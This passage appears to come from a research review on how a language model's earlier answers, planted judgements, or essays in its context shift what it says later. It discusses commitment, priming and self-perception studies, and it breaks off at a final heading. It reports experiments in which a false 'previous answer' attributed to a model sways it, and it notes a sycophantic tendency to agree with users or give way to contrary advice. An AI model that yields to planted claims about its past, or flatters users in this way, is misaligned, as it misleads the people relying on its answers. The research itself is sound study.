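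The heads help explain the reversal in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. The ten heads that mattered most when it played a survey respondent pushed the second answer the opposite way when it played an assistant. In the other five models Armstrong tested under both prompts, the same heads still reproduced 52 to 88 percent of the coupling.

### What removal costs

Removing the shared direction to make a model judge each question independently can also damage the model's other abilities. Armstrong tested for this, starting with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. In 14 of the 19 chat-trained models, removing the direction at every token raised perplexity by no more than 9 percent. In Qwen3-32B it rose by 81 percent, and in Gemma-2-27B it rose to more than 15 times its original value. Gemma-2-27B also lost 23 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

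Most of this damage came from the first token of the context. Many models direct a large share of their attention to that token, whatever it is, and the network's state there contains a few extremely large numbers. When Armstrong left that token alone, the coupling stayed just as low, while perplexity rose by at most 1.3 percent in 18 of the 19 models and by 10 percent in Gemma-2-27B.

Removing the direction can also change a model's answers to questions asked on their own, with no earlier answer in the context. Even with the first token left alone, Qwen3-4B gave the same standalone answer to only 66 percent of questions and Qwen3-1.7B to 60 percent. Sixteen of the 19 models kept at least 90 percent of their answers. Armstrong concludes that the shared direction partly represents a general disposition to say yes or no. So in the models with the largest changes, removing the direction doesn't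 simply restore the answer the model would have given in a fresh conversation.

Armstrong also did not test the procedure on tasks where a model needs to be consistent. For example, when a chatbot helps someone plan a trip, its earlier answer about whether they need a visa should affect its later advice.

### Reversing the order of two questions

In ordinary use, the model writes the first answer itself, but a user or researcher chooses which question comes first. Reversing the order changes both the question and the answer that the model reads before its next reply.

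*A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2013) describes a September 1997 Gallup poll that asked Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Among people asked about Clinton first, 50 percent said yes for Clinton and 60 percent for Gore. Among those asked about Gore first, 68 percent said yes for Gore and 57 percent for Clinton. Gore therefore led by 18 points in answers to the first question and by 3 points in answers to the second.

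Wang and Busemeyer use the mathematics of measurement in quantum physics to explain such results. They represent a person's belief as an arrow in a space of possible opinions. Answering a question turns the arrow to line up with the answer, so the person approaches the next question with a changed belief. Without being fitted to data, the model predicts that the proportion of people who answer yes to one question and no to the other should be the same in both orders. This prediction is called the QQ equality (for "quantum question"). In the Gallup poll, the proportion was 22.1 percent in one order and 22.5 percent in the other.

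Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, reports that the equality held closely across 72 sets of data on people, and asks whether it would reveal how a language model's answers influence each other. Kang proves that it can't do so alone, because simple repetition also satisfies it. If people repeated their first answer 40 percent of the time and otherwise answered the second question as if it had come first, the Gallup figures would put Gore's rating in second place at 0.6 × 68 + 0.4 × 50, or 61 percent, and Clinton's at 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 68, or 57 percent. Those are almost exactly the poll's results, and the two answers would differ equally often in both orders, as the equality requires. However, they would differ 30 percent of the time, compared with about 22 percent in the poll. One likely reason is that both answers depend partly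 on how much a person trusts politicians in general.

Kang tested 18 pairs of questions on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model whose coupling changed sign in Armstrong's study. Ten of the pairs came from real surveys. After each first question, Kang inserted each possible answer, measured the model's answer to the second question, and weighted each result by how likely the model was to give that first answer. The calculation therefore counts each conversation in proportion to how often the model would have produced it.

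The equality failed for 13 of the 18 pairs, but these failures are weak evidence about how the model works, because it usually put nearly all the probability on one answer. For 17 of the pairs, it was more than 99 percent certain at most of the points where Kang measured it. When the model was asked to play a survey respondent, seven of the eight pairs tested showed the same near-certainty. When a model is this certain, a small change in its scores can turn a near-certain yes into a near-certain no, which makes the order effect look enormous.

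In one pair, the model always gave the same answer to both questions, whichever came first, so the pair satisfied the QQ equality perfectly. The order still had a large effect. The model said yes to both questions 39 percent of the time in one order and no to both every time in the other.

For 13 of the pairs, the model answered with the letter A or B, and Kang ran each pair twice, swapping the meanings of the letters the second time. For four pairs, the swap alone changed whether the equality held. The 39 percent above is also partly an average over two labellings that gave different results. A researcher who uses only one labelling can therefore mistake a letter preference for an effect of question order.

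Armstrong's questions partly share this problem. In about two thirds of the question pairs given to chat-trained models, the model was at least 99 percent certain of its second answer when asked the second question alone. For those pairs, even a clear coupling between the answers will often not change the answer a user sees.

Question order can also affect a study's conclusions when researchers use models in place of human respondents. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) simulated a survey about a proposed affordable-housing project. Among 843 real people, support fell 0.29 points more among homeowners than among renters when the project moved closer to their homes. Qwen 2.5 14B came closest to that difference, with 0.24. But that figure averaged the results from two question orders, which differed by 0.37 points, more than the effect the researchers wanted to reproduce.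 Question order also shifted the estimates from three other models. The shift among people was close to zero, although the researchers did not directly test whether the models were more sensitive to order than people.

### Priming or commitment

Armstrong inserted the first answer, which shows that the earlier word itself changes the later answer. Armstrong calls this "self-commitment", but the first answer was in the model's turn in every conversation, so the experiment doesn't show that the word has to be the model's own. A "Yes" from the user might have had the same effect. Armstrong compares the earlier answer to evidence that a model uses to update a belief, and such evidence could also come from the user.

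Removing the shared direction doesn't show whether the effect is commitment or priming either. The direction distinguishes "Yes" from "No" inside the network, so removing it takes away most of the information about the first answer, which would eliminate either one. The study also has no unrelated first questions, so it can't rule out a general tendency to say yes or no.

The survey prompt tells the model to answer as a randomly selected adult, so the earlier "Yes" belongs to an invented person. A model might keep that person's answers consistent without giving special weight to what it says as an assistant. The assistant prompt is closer to an ordinary chat, but Armstrong used it with only six models.

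Armstrong inserted all of the first answers, and some were probably answers the model would almost never have given. Every question called for a yes or a no, but a chatbot asked whether most politicians are honest would normally write a paragraph with qualifications. The models are open-weight releases from 2024 and 2025, well behind current systems. Some could reason before answering, but Armstrong switched that off.

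A small change would let Armstrong's design test for commitment. The user, instead of the model, would answer "Yes" or "No" to whether chess is a sport.

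## Whether it matters that the earlier answer was the model's own

If a chatbot sticks to an answer because it gave that answer itself, it should stick to it less firmly when the prompt attributes the answer to someone else. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested this with factual questions in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*.

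### Showing or hiding the first answer

Most of their results come from Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model from Google. It answered 2,000 two-option questions about the latitudes of cities, such as whether Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. A second prompt then offered advice from another language model and asked for a final answer. The experimenters had invented this adviser. They made its answer agree with Gemma's first answer, disagree with it, or appear only as "xx", and gave the adviser a stated accuracy of between 50 and 100 percent.

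Gemma's first answer appeared in its own turn above the advice in half of the runs, and the experimenters replaced it with "xx" in the other half. Psychologists can't run this comparison on people, because people can't forget an answer on request. With a language model, the experimenters could record the first answer and its probability, then leave both out of the second turn.

Gemma changed its answer in 32.5 percent of the runs where the first answer was hidden and 13.1 percent of those where it was visible. These averages combine three very different situations:

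| Advice | Changed answer when hidden (%) | Changed answer when visible (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the first answer | close to 0 | 0 |
| None | about 12 | 0 |
| Disagrees with the first answer | 85.0 | 39.2 |

With no advice and its first answer hidden, Gemma sometimes switched because its replies are partly random and the wording of the prompt had changed slightly. When it could see its answer, it never switched unless advice opposed that answer. Seeing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the answer contained no new information about the city. GPT-4o and o1-preview, two OpenAI models from 2024, also kept their answers more often when they could see them. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, a term from research on people who come to think better of an option after choosing it.

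To test whether Gemma was only copying, the researchers asked it which of two numbers was even and put the wrong answer in Gemma's turn. It changed that answer 74.5 percent of the time, compared with 8.8 percent when the turn contained its real answer. So it was reading the question again, at least when the question was easy. Another version used fictitious cities and listed the latitudes of 400 of them in the prompt, so the facts were as visible as the first answer. Gemma still changed its answer about half as often when its first answer was visible as when it was hidden (17.2 percent against 33.2 percent).

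### The same answer from another model

The experimenters then told the model that the first answer came from a different language model of similar size. The final answer differed from the first 33.2 percent of the time when the first was visible and 31.3 percent when it was hidden, which is not a reliable difference. When the first answer was labelled as the model's own, showing it had reduced changes by 19 percentage points. Only the answer's stated source had changed, so this is good evidence of a commitment effect.

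The result is surprisingly clean, however. Models copy and continue text whoever wrote it, so one would expect some influence to survive the change of author. An ideal reasoner would also have shown the opposite pattern, because its own earlier answer gives it no information about a city that it couldn't work out again, whereas a separate model's agreement is some evidence that the answer is right. In the rest of the experiment, opposing advice from another model usually changed Gemma's answer, so Gemma wasn't simply ignoring other models.

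Perhaps the model gave little weight to an answer from "another model" compared with advice that had a stated accuracy. A test using an answer with no named author would have shown whether the model gave extra weight to its own answer or discounted the other model's.

### Too much weight on contrary advice

Kumaran and colleagues compared Gemma's confidence with that of an ideal observer who follows Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. In terms of odds, the rule is:

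odds after advice = odds before × (chance of this advice if the answer is right ÷ chance of it if the answer is wrong)

Suppose a model is 80 percent confident in its answer, or odds of 4 to 1, and an adviser who is right 70 percent of the time disagrees. The adviser had a 30 percent chance of disagreeing if the answer is right and a 70 percent chance if it is wrong. The new odds are 4 × 0.3 / 0.7, or about 1.7 to 1, so confidence should fall to 63 percent. If the same adviser agrees, confidence should rise to 90 percent.

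With its first answer hidden and no advice, Gemma matched this benchmark almost exactly. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma's confidence fell on average by 2.58 times as much as it should have. In the example, it would fall by 43 points instead of 17, to 37 percent, which is low enough for the model to switch answers. Supporting advice had nearly the right effect, with a ratio of 1.1. When the first answer was visible, Gemma still gave opposing advice about twice its proper weight, after a correction for the confidence it gained from seeing that answer.

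Part of this asymmetry may come from measuring confidence in percentages, since a model at 80 percent has much more room to fall than to rise. If the model doubled the weight of all advice on the log-odds scale, the ratios in the example would still differ, at 2.2 for opposing advice and 1.5 for supporting advice. This effect would explain only part of the reported gap.

Gemma overreacted most clearly to worthless advice. The prompt explained that 50 percent accuracy was no better than chance, so an ideal observer would ignore an adviser that accurate. But when Gemma's own answer was hidden, it switched to such an adviser's answer more often than not unless its initial confidence was above 77 percent. For advisers with accuracies of 60 and 70 percent, that threshold rose to 92 and 96 percent, while an ideal observer's would be 60 and 70 percent.

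A visible first answer made Gemma overconfident, and opposing advice made it underconfident. When both were present, the errors partly cancelled. Under opposing advice, Gemma's confidence was 0.30 below the benchmark when its first answer was hidden and 0.09 above it when the answer was visible. Hiding a model's earlier answers to make it more responsive to new information might therefore make it too responsive to opposing advice.

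Experiments in which several models debate a question also show models giving way to others. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, had copies of the same model answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again. Each copy saw its own previous answer and one from a peer, with labels that identified them. Where the two disagreed, the experimenters counted how often the model moved to the peer's answer and how often it repeated its own. They describe the difference with a formula:

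difference = (belief in the peer's answer − belief in its own + weight on the peer − weight on itself) / total

Suppose a model has 3 units of belief in each of two answers and chooses between them in proportion to its belief. If labeling one answer as its own adds 1 unit and labeling the other as a peer's adds 3, the model chooses the peer's answer 60 percent of the time. If each label adds 2 units, it chooses each answer half of the time. Because the peer was another copy of the same model, neither answer should be better on average, so a consistent preference for one must come from the labels.

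In most of the tests, models preferred the peer's answer. The largest reported difference was 0.608, for a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on a test of general knowledge, and removing the labels reduced it to 0.024. Mistral-7B instead favoured its own answers on school mathematics. So ownership matters in these debates too, but models usually give their own answers less weight than a peer's. This is compatible with Kumaran and colleagues' result, because a model may give its own answer more weight than it deserves and a disagreeing peer's answer even more. The formula gives only the difference between the two weights, so it can't show whether a model overrates its peer's answer or underrates its own.

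### Planting a moral judgement

Questions of fact have right answers, which can lead a model to abandon an earlier wrong one. *Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) instead used 78 moral dilemmas, such as whether it is acceptable to break a promise to prevent serious harm. Eight models rated each dilemma from 1 to 7, where 1 and 7 were strong preferences for opposite options. Wang and Koch then asked again, adding a line to the prompt that attributed a different rating to the model itself, the user or another AI. For example, a model that favoured 5 might be told that its previous answer was 2.

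They counted the model as adopting the planted rating if it now gave that rating a higher probability than its original favourite. These are the percentages of cases in which that happened:

| Model | Attributed to the model | To the user | To another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 100 | 100 | 61 |
| GPT-4o | 91 | 44 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80 | 61 | 49 |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 41 | 13 | 14 |
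| GPT-5.4-mini | 20 | 14 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19 | 12 | 7 |
| Phi-4 | 18 | 18 | 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 13 | 11 | 8 |

Every model adopted a rating more often when the prompt attributed it to that model than to another AI. Comparing against ratings attributed to the user is a stricter test, because models also tend to agree with their users. No model adopted the user's rating more often than its own supposed rating, but Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5 adopted both equally often, and GPT-5.4's gap of 2.5 points could be chance.

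The effect is much smaller in the newer models. Among the five that Wang and Koch class as newer, only Qwen-3.7-Max has a gap of more than 13 points between answers attributed to itself and answers attributed to another AI. A plain instruction affected these models far more than a claim that they had given the earlier answer. GPT-5.4, for example, adopted 85 percent of planted ratings when the prompt told it to consider the rating, and 12 percent when the prompt presented the rating as its previous answer.

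On 20 of the dilemmas, four of the models also saw the planted rating with no author, introduced as "An earlier response to this question was". GPT-4o adopted 11 percent of these unsigned ratings, compared with 81 percent of those presented as its own and 13 percent of those presented as another AI's. The large effect in GPT-4o therefore comes from giving extra weight to its own answer, not from giving less weight to other AIs' answers. Qwen-3.7-Max showed the same pattern with a smaller gap, at 10 percent for unsigned ratings, 33 percent for its own and 10 percent for another AI's. GPT-5.4-mini did not, adopting 23 percent of the unsigned ratings and 19 percent of those presented as its own.

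Unlike the unsigned line, the signed line began with "Note that" and contained the word "your". Wang and Koch tried each alone. In Qwen-3.7-Max, "your" was enough for the whole effect. GPT-4o needed both, adopting 24 percent of the ratings with "your" alone and 13 percent with "Note that" alone. An effect that depends this much on two opening words may partly reflect how strongly the prompt draws attention to the rating.

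### Whether the planted judgement survives an argument

After a model adopted a planted rating, Wang and Koch presented the dilemma again with an argument for the model's original favourite. GPT-4o still preferred the planted rating in 26 percent of these cases. Five other models did so in 27 to 42 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 47 percent and Qwen-2.5 in 86 percent. Wang and Koch compare this to how people defend a position they have committed to.

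The design doesn't quite support the comparison. The counterargument came in a fresh conversation that repeated the line about the planted rating but left out the reply in which the model had adopted it, so the model had no record of having taken that position. The test therefore measures how often the original line still sways the model when an argument opposes it.

Wang and Koch also found that the supposed author made no difference at this stage. In GPT-4o, persistence was about 24 percent whether the rating was attributed to the model, the user or another AI. They conclude that attribution affects whether a model adopts a position but not whether it keeps it, but the three groups contain different cases. GPT-4o adopted nearly every rating attributed to itself and only 17 percent of those attributed to another AI, and the few it adopted from another AI were probably ones it already found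 acceptable. If attribution had stopped mattering, one might expect GPT-4o to keep those ratings more often than the rest after a counterargument. Equal persistence could mean that GPT-4o was still more likely to keep a less plausible rating when it was attributed to itself.

### Confidence over several turns

If seeing an answer once makes a model more confident in it, repeatedly elaborating on its own answer over a long conversation might raise its confidence further. Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, predicted this for three more recent models but did not find it. Each model answered 15 questions and then responded to four neutral requests, such as a request for more detail or for its reasons. Harshavardhan compared the confidence the model reported at the first and fifth turns, and also asked the same questions repeatedly in fresh conversations.

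Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence fell by 3.2 percentage points on average. GPT-5.2's rose by 0.7 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 0.1, but neither change is distinguishable from no change. In fresh conversations, Claude's confidence fell by only 0.4 points, so the conversation itself seems to have lowered it. Nearly all of the 3.2-point drop came from the open-ended questions, where Claude's confidence fell by an average of 9.4 points. None of the models' confidence changed on factual questions, where they were already close to certain.

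There were only five open-ended questions per model, so one or two unusual conversations could account for much of the result. Harshavardhan also reports that the models' confidence matched their accuracy better when they answered the same questions again in fresh conversations, and that continuing one conversation prevented this improvement. But the models had no access to their earlier answers in the fresh conversations, so the improvement must have some other source, such as noisy scoring.

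The lack of a rise in confidence is still informative. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, the answer shown to Gemma was a single letter, whereas a model that elaborates on its answer writes out reasons, which can include exceptions and doubts. Asking for more detail may also suggest that the first answer was incomplete. The elaboration experiment didn't vary the apparent author, so neither a fall nor a rise in confidence would be evidence about commitment.

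### A statement of authorship and a place in the conversation

An experimenter can attribute text to a model by putting it in the model's turn or by stating that the model wrote it. Kumaran and colleagues did both, since Gemma's first answer appeared in its own turn and the next message called it "your original answer". Wang and Koch only stated it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models rated an action more leniently when it appeared in their own turn, while only telling them they had produced it made little difference.

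That seems to conflict with GPT-4o adopting 91 percent of the ratings attributed to it, and with *Who Flips?*, where a claim of authorship made arguments more persuasive. The age of the models probably explains part of the difference. In most of the newer models Wang and Koch tested, a statement of authorship had a small effect, which is close to what Khullar and colleagues found.

The tasks also differ. Without a statement like "Your previous answer was 2", a model has no access to what it supposedly concluded. But it can evaluate a piece of code directly, so information about who wrote the code adds little.

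There is also evidence that some models represent their own turns differently from other text. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the states that 25 open-weight models computed for the same text when it appeared in an assistant, user or system message. In 13 models, the states for the assistant version were distinct from those for the other two. Seven of those 13 recognised their own messages when asked who had written them, while none of the other 12 could.

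To test whether the mark causes a model to recognize a message as its own, researchers edited it in six models. They overwrote the part of the network's state that best distinguished assistant messages from user messages, using values from the same text in a user message. The models then almost never identified the message as their own. The reverse edit made them identify some of the user's messages as their own, though much less reliably in some models than in others. The edits also affected a guessing game in which a message announced that its writer had picked the secret number. Even with no question about authorship, the edited models were more likely to play the wrong role, waiting for a guess when they should have made one or guessing when they should have waited.

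A statement in the prompt does not necessarily produce this mark, which could explain why words and placement have different effects. Experimenters could also test for commitment without changing any words by removing the mark from an earlier answer and checking whether the model becomes more likely to revise it. In the 12 models without the mark, an answer in the assistant's turn may have little more effect than the same answer from the user. If so, coupling between yes-or-no answers could involve commitment in some models but not others.

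### When an earlier answer is evidence

Kumaran and colleagues suggest that a visible answer may serve as a proxy for the evidence that produced it. This can be a good reason for a model to stand by its answer, for instance when developers remove its reasoning from later turns and leave only the answer.

Suppose a model is right 90 percent of the time after long reasoning and 75 percent of the time when it answers immediately. It has told a user that they don't need a visa, and an adviser who is right 80 percent of the time disagrees. If the model reasoned first, the odds that its answer was right were 9 to 1, and the disagreement reduces them to 9 × 0.2 / 0.8, or 2.25 to 1. The answer is still 69 percent likely to be right, so the model should keep it. If the model answered immediately, the odds started at 3 to 1 and fall to 0.75 to 1, so it should switch.

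Once the reasoning is gone, the context may contain the same few words whether the model or the user gave the answer. But if the model usually reasons before replying, there are grounds for it to give more weight to its own earlier answer than to the same words from a user who may have guessed, because who gave the answer is a clue to how they reached it. So an effect that disappears when the author changes is a commitment effect by definition, but it isn't necessarily a bias.

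In the latitude experiment, Gemma answered in a fixed format without reasoning first, so its first answer was a random draw from probabilities it could compute again from the same question. Seeing that answer should not have changed its confidence at all. The case of o1-preview is less clear, because it reasons before answering and the second prompt showed its answer without the reasoning. Its greater tendency to keep an answer it could see may have been partly justified.

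Kumaran and colleagues also point to an experiment in which people judged the general direction of a field of moving dots and then estimated the exact direction. Their estimates were biased towards their first judgement. One explanation is that people commit to a choice to avoid the effort of keeping every other possibility in mind. This explanation fits a language model less well, since the full question is still in its context when it answers again.

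An inserted answer has no reasoning behind it, and a model that relies on its earlier turns can't always detect the insertion. A false statement about its past should be easier to resist when the model can judge the question again. GPT-4o was usually confident in its original ratings of the moral dilemmas, so it had reason to doubt a claim that it had given a different one, but it adopted the claimed rating in nine cases out of ten.

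## Whether writing an argument changes the view a model then states

Unlike a one-word answer, a longer reply can fill the context with arguments for one side, often written only because a user asked for them. Suppose a student preparing for a debate asks a chatbot for a speech in favour of rent control, then asks what the chatbot itself thinks of rent control. Because the model wrote the speech on request, the speech isn't evidence of its own view, and its answer should be the same as in a fresh conversation. People who argue for a side on request sometimes move towards it afterwards, and psychologists have two main theories of why.

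### Two theories of attitude change

According to Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, people feel discomfort when their thoughts conflict, and they may change an attitude to relieve it. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, apply the theory to someone who privately believes one thing and has publicly said the opposite. Knowing both facts creates dissonance. A good reason for having spoken, such as a reward or a threat, reduces it. They treat the total as depending on a fraction:

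D / (D + C)

D is the combined weight of the thoughts that conflict with the public statement, and C is the combined weight of those that support it. Suppose the private belief has a weight of 4. A small reward with a weight of 1 gives a dissonance of 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8, while a large one with a weight of 12 gives 4/(4 + 12), or 0.25. One way to reduce dissonance is to start believing what one said, so a reward barely large enough to make someone speak should change their opinion the most.

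To test this, Festinger and Carlsmith had Stanford students spend an hour loading spools onto a tray and turning pegs. They then paid some of the students to tell the next participant that the tasks were fun. Later, the students rated how enjoyable the tasks had been, from −5 to +5. The average was −0.45 among students who had not praised the tasks, −0.05 among those paid $20 to praise them, and +1.35 among those paid $1. Each group had only 20 students.

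Daryl Bem's self-perception theory explains the same result without assuming any discomfort. Bem proposed that people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour, much as an observer would. An observer who sees a student praise the tasks for $20 can attribute the praise to the money. If the student is paid only $1, the praise looks more sincere, and the student draws the same conclusion about himself.

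Both theories predict that people change their opinions more when they believe they chose to act. Festinger's explanation is that people who were ordered to speak have a strong reason for having done so, and therefore feel little dissonance. Bem's is that an act done under orders is poor evidence of what a person thinks. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) points out that the two theories often predict the same behaviour in the classic experiments. *Dissonance and self-perception*, a 1977 review, proposes that Bem's theory applies to acts that fit a person's existing attitude and Festinger's to acts that go against it.

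Self-perception theory is easier to apply to a language model than dissonance theory, because it requires only an inference from a record of behaviour, which the model's context provides. Dissonance theory also requires something that functions like discomfort.

A simpler possible explanation is that the arguments themselves change the view. Festinger and Carlsmith describe experiments by Janis and King in which people who improvised a speech changed their opinions more than people who heard one or read one aloud. Janis and King thought the speakers had convinced themselves by thinking up new arguments. If the arguments cause the change, a model might respond to an essay in its context regardless of who wrote it.

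### Essays for and against Putin

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, adapted this kind of experiment for GPT-4o, using the ChatGPT website in late 2024. In their first study, GPT-4o wrote an essay of about 600 words in each of 150 conversations. Fifty essays supported the Russian leader Vladimir Putin, 50 opposed him, and 50 were controls about the normal distribution. For the Putin essays, the researchers told the model that it could freely choose which side to argue, but that they already had enough essays on one side and needed more on the other. Psychologists use the same method to give people a sense of choice while getting nearly all of them to argue the requested side.

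GPT-4o then rated Putin from 1 to 7 on his overall leadership, his effect on Russia, his economic policies and his vision. The prompt described this as an unrelated task and told the model to rely on its broad knowledge of Putin, not on the essay. The researchers asked each question in a separate branch of the conversation, so that no rating could affect another. Compared with the control conversations, the ratings were much higher after essays in favour of Putin and much lower after essays against him.

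This could be priming, since praise in the context makes further praise more likely. Lehr and colleagues call that a "context window effect", and they reasoned that it shouldn't depend on whether the model had a choice. Their second study therefore varied the choice, with 900 conversations in six groups of 150. Half of the prompts offered a choice as before. The others told GPT-4o that it must write a particular kind of essay and added "I insist". The researchers combined the four ratings into one score, on a scale where 0 is the average of all the conversations and 1 is one standard deviation:

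| Essay | No choice | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Control | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The gap between the two kinds of Putin essay was 1.76 when the model had no choice of which to write and 2.32 when it did, so about three quarters of the larger gap was present without a choice. Both theories would predict little change in people who had no choice, and Lehr and colleagues accept that a context window effect may explain this part of the gap.

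Measured from the control scores, choice added 0.29 to the effect of a favourable essay and 0.27 to the effect of a hostile one. Without that adjustment, choice seems to have mattered more for the favourable essays, partly because scores in the control conversations also rose slightly when the prompt offered a choice.

### How large the effect is

Lehr and colleagues report most of their results as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. Between the essays for and against Putin, *d* was 3.23 without a choice and 4.18 with one. If the scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 1 means that a randomly picked conversation with the favourable essay has a higher score than a randomly picked one with the unfavourable essay 76 percent of the time. At 3.23 this rises to about 99 percent, and at 4.18 to 99.8 percent.

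Lehr and colleagues note that research on people doesn't produce effects this large, but the comparison is a little misleading. People in an experiment have different opinions and experiences, which spreads out their answers and lowers *d*. The 150 conversations in each group all came from one model, so their scores differed mostly because its output is partly random.

A pilot study shows how much the spread matters. It asked only about Putin's overall leadership, and its prompt did not tell GPT-4o to ignore the essay. These are the average ratings out of 7:

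| Essay | No choice | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 5.24 | 5.14 |
| Control | 3.98 | 3.97 |
| Against Putin | 2.88 | 2.10 |

Giving GPT-4o a choice widened the gap between its ratings after the favourable and hostile essays from 2.36 points to 3.04, or by 29 percent. The effect size *d* rose proportionally more, from 4.4 to 7.9, because the ratings within each group also varied less. Even without a choice, writing the essay moved GPT-4o from calling Putin a slightly bad leader to calling him a slightly good one.

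The effect of choice was less consistent than the effect of the essay. In this pilot, it appeared only after hostile essays. Lehr and colleagues ran 12 pilots in all. Most agreed with their main results, but a few, particularly those with weaker wording, supported an effect of choice less clearly. The researchers had expected to find no such effect.

### Whether choice produced better essays

GPT-4o might have written more persuasive essays when it had a choice, and then responded to the better arguments. To check, Lehr and colleagues had Claude 3.5 rate the 600 Putin essays from the second study on how good a leader the writer seemed to think Putin was, how positively the essay portrayed him, how clear it was, and how satisfying it would be to a reader who already agreed. The researchers had planned to ask how persuasive each essay was, but Claude refused to call any pro-Putin essay persuasive.

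The differences were small. Favourable essays written with a choice were more positive about Putin than those written under orders (6.41 against 6.28 out of 7). Hostile essays written with a choice were less hostile (1.14 against 1.04), although the ratings of Putin that followed them were lower. After the researchers adjusted for all four of Claude's ratings, the extra gap associated with choice fell only from 0.56 to 0.53.

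This makes essay quality an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out every difference between the essays. Most of Claude's ratings were close to one end of the scale, so subtle differences would hardly show, and four ratings leave out much about a 600-word text. The experimenters could solve this problem by inserting the same essay as the model's reply to both versions of the prompt and checking whether the wording about choice still changed the model's later ratings.

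### When the user supplies the essay

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the first Putin study three times. In some conversations the model wrote the essay, as before, and in others the essay was part of the user's message. One version used the chat website, and another sent the messages through the developer interface. The third put the whole exchange into a single block of text, labelled as either the user's or the model's.

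The ratings moved toward the essay's position in every condition. An essay can therefore affect the model's ratings even if the model neither wrote it nor appears to have written it, so the first Putin study is not evidence of commitment. The result also fits Janis and King's idea that the arguments themselves change people's views. A person who improvises a speech may think of arguments that a listener never hears, but a language model has the essay's arguments in its context whether or not it wrote them.

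Cummins and colleagues also argue that the model does not meaningfully distinguish its own text from the user's. That is too strong as a general claim. Some models compute different internal states for the same message depending on whether it appears in the user's turn or the model's, and GPT-4o itself adopts planted moral ratings far more often when the prompt attributes them to it. Even if an effect appears in every condition, it could still be larger when the model wrote the essay, so measuring commitment requires comparing the sizes of the effects. That comparison would also be imperfect, because a user who supplies a pro-Putin essay may seem to admire Putin, and chatbots tend to agree with their users.

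Their other objection is that everything a language model does depends on its context, so a "context window effect" isn't an alternative to any other explanation. This is correct, but it doesn't explain why one context has a larger effect than another. Cummins and colleagues repeated the study in which every Putin essay came with a nominal choice. They did not vary the choice, so their experiments don't test the result on which Lehr and colleagues based their main conclusion.

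In *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr and colleagues reject the charge that they treated GPT-4o as human. They point out that they had described the model as mimicking dissonance and had said that the results do not indicate sentience. They also present new data that they say "invalidate" the evidence against them. Such data would support a commitment effect only if they showed that the model's stated view shifts more when the essay is its own, or that choice matters only in that case.

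### What the effect of choice could mean

Lehr and colleagues argue that if choice makes a difference, there must be an agent making the choice, at least as a point of reference in the model's processing. They call this a functional analogue of a self. They think GPT-4o most likely reproduces a human pattern that it absorbed from language, and they don't claim that it is conscious or feels discomfort.

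The two prompts also differed in ways unrelated to choice. The one that offered a choice gave a reason for wanting one kind of essay. The other gave no reason, was blunter and repeated its demand. Cummins and colleagues note that small changes in wording can have large effects on a model's output. Testing a polite order and a curt offer of a choice would help to separate the effects of tone from those of choice, but neither of Lehr and colleagues' main studies included such prompts.

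Even if choice itself caused the effect, the model may have been making an inference that would apply to any writer. Someone who learns that an author's employer demanded a pro-Putin essay will treat the essay as weak evidence of what the author believes. A language model predicting how the author would then rate Putin could discount the essay in the same way, whether the author was the assistant, the user or a character in a story. This explanation is close to Bem's theory, except that the model doesn't have to regard the author as itself.

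An experiment could test this by telling the model that someone else wrote the essay, either freely or under orders, and then asking the model for its own rating of Putin. If free choice affected the rating only when the model had written the essay itself, that would be good evidence of a commitment effect. If it had the same effect whoever wrote the essay, the model would be responding to information about how the essay came about.

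GPT-4o may also have learned the expected result from its training text. Teaching materials such as FORRT's *Cognitive Dissonance* retell the Festinger and Carlsmith experiment, and the Putin prompts closely follow the standard wording of later studies. A model could learn from such accounts that people change their minds more after a free choice, and reproduce the pattern whether or not people reliably behave that way. It could equally have learned the pattern from ordinary writing, where people tend to stand by what they volunteered to say. A task that looks nothing like the classic experiments would help distinguish these possibilities.

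Dissonance is an awkward name for the result. *Dissonance reduction as emotion regulation* describes the usual human experiment, in which people write an essay that contradicts an attitude they have already stated. GPT-4o had stated no attitude before it wrote. In the pilot, its leadership ratings after the control essays were almost exactly neutral, so the hostile essays contradicted its view no more than the favourable ones did. Both kinds of essay shifted its ratings.

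No one appears to have published a repeat of the choice experiment on a model from 2026. Other effects of earlier text have weakened since GPT-4o. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (2026) gave models the same evidence about a crime in different orders. Both GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.2 rated guilt higher when the incriminating evidence came last, but the effect was substantially smaller in GPT-5.2. The influence of an essay may have weakened too, but an essay is much longer than the planted ratings that newer models mostly resist.

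### Building the theories as programs

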